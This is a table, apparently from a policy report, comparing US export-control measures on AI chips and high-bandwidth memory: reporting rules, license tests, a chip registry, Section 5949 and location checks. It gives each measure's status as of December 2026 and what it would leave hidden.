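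| Measure | Gap it would close | Status on December 6, 2026 | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from memory makers | BIS doesn't know how many stacks the makers sell or who buys them first | Not required | Resales, and memory from makers that don't report |
| License test for packaged memory | Packages with weak processors can carry HBM to China without a license | Not adopted as a general rule | The memory's maker, and illegal shipments |
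| Hardware bills of materials | Buyers don't know who made the parts | Voluntary | Quantities and resales |
| Section 5949 | Federal agencies don't know whether products contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC | Law; ban starts December 23, 2027 | The makers of permitted parts |
| Chip registry | BIS loses track of chips after the first sale | Does not exist | Unregistered chips, and memory makers unless the registry lists their stacks |
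| Location checks | Sellers and BIS can't tell whether a chip has moved | Nvidia's requirement announced; Chip Security Act not yet law | Remote users, the memory's maker, and chips without the feature |
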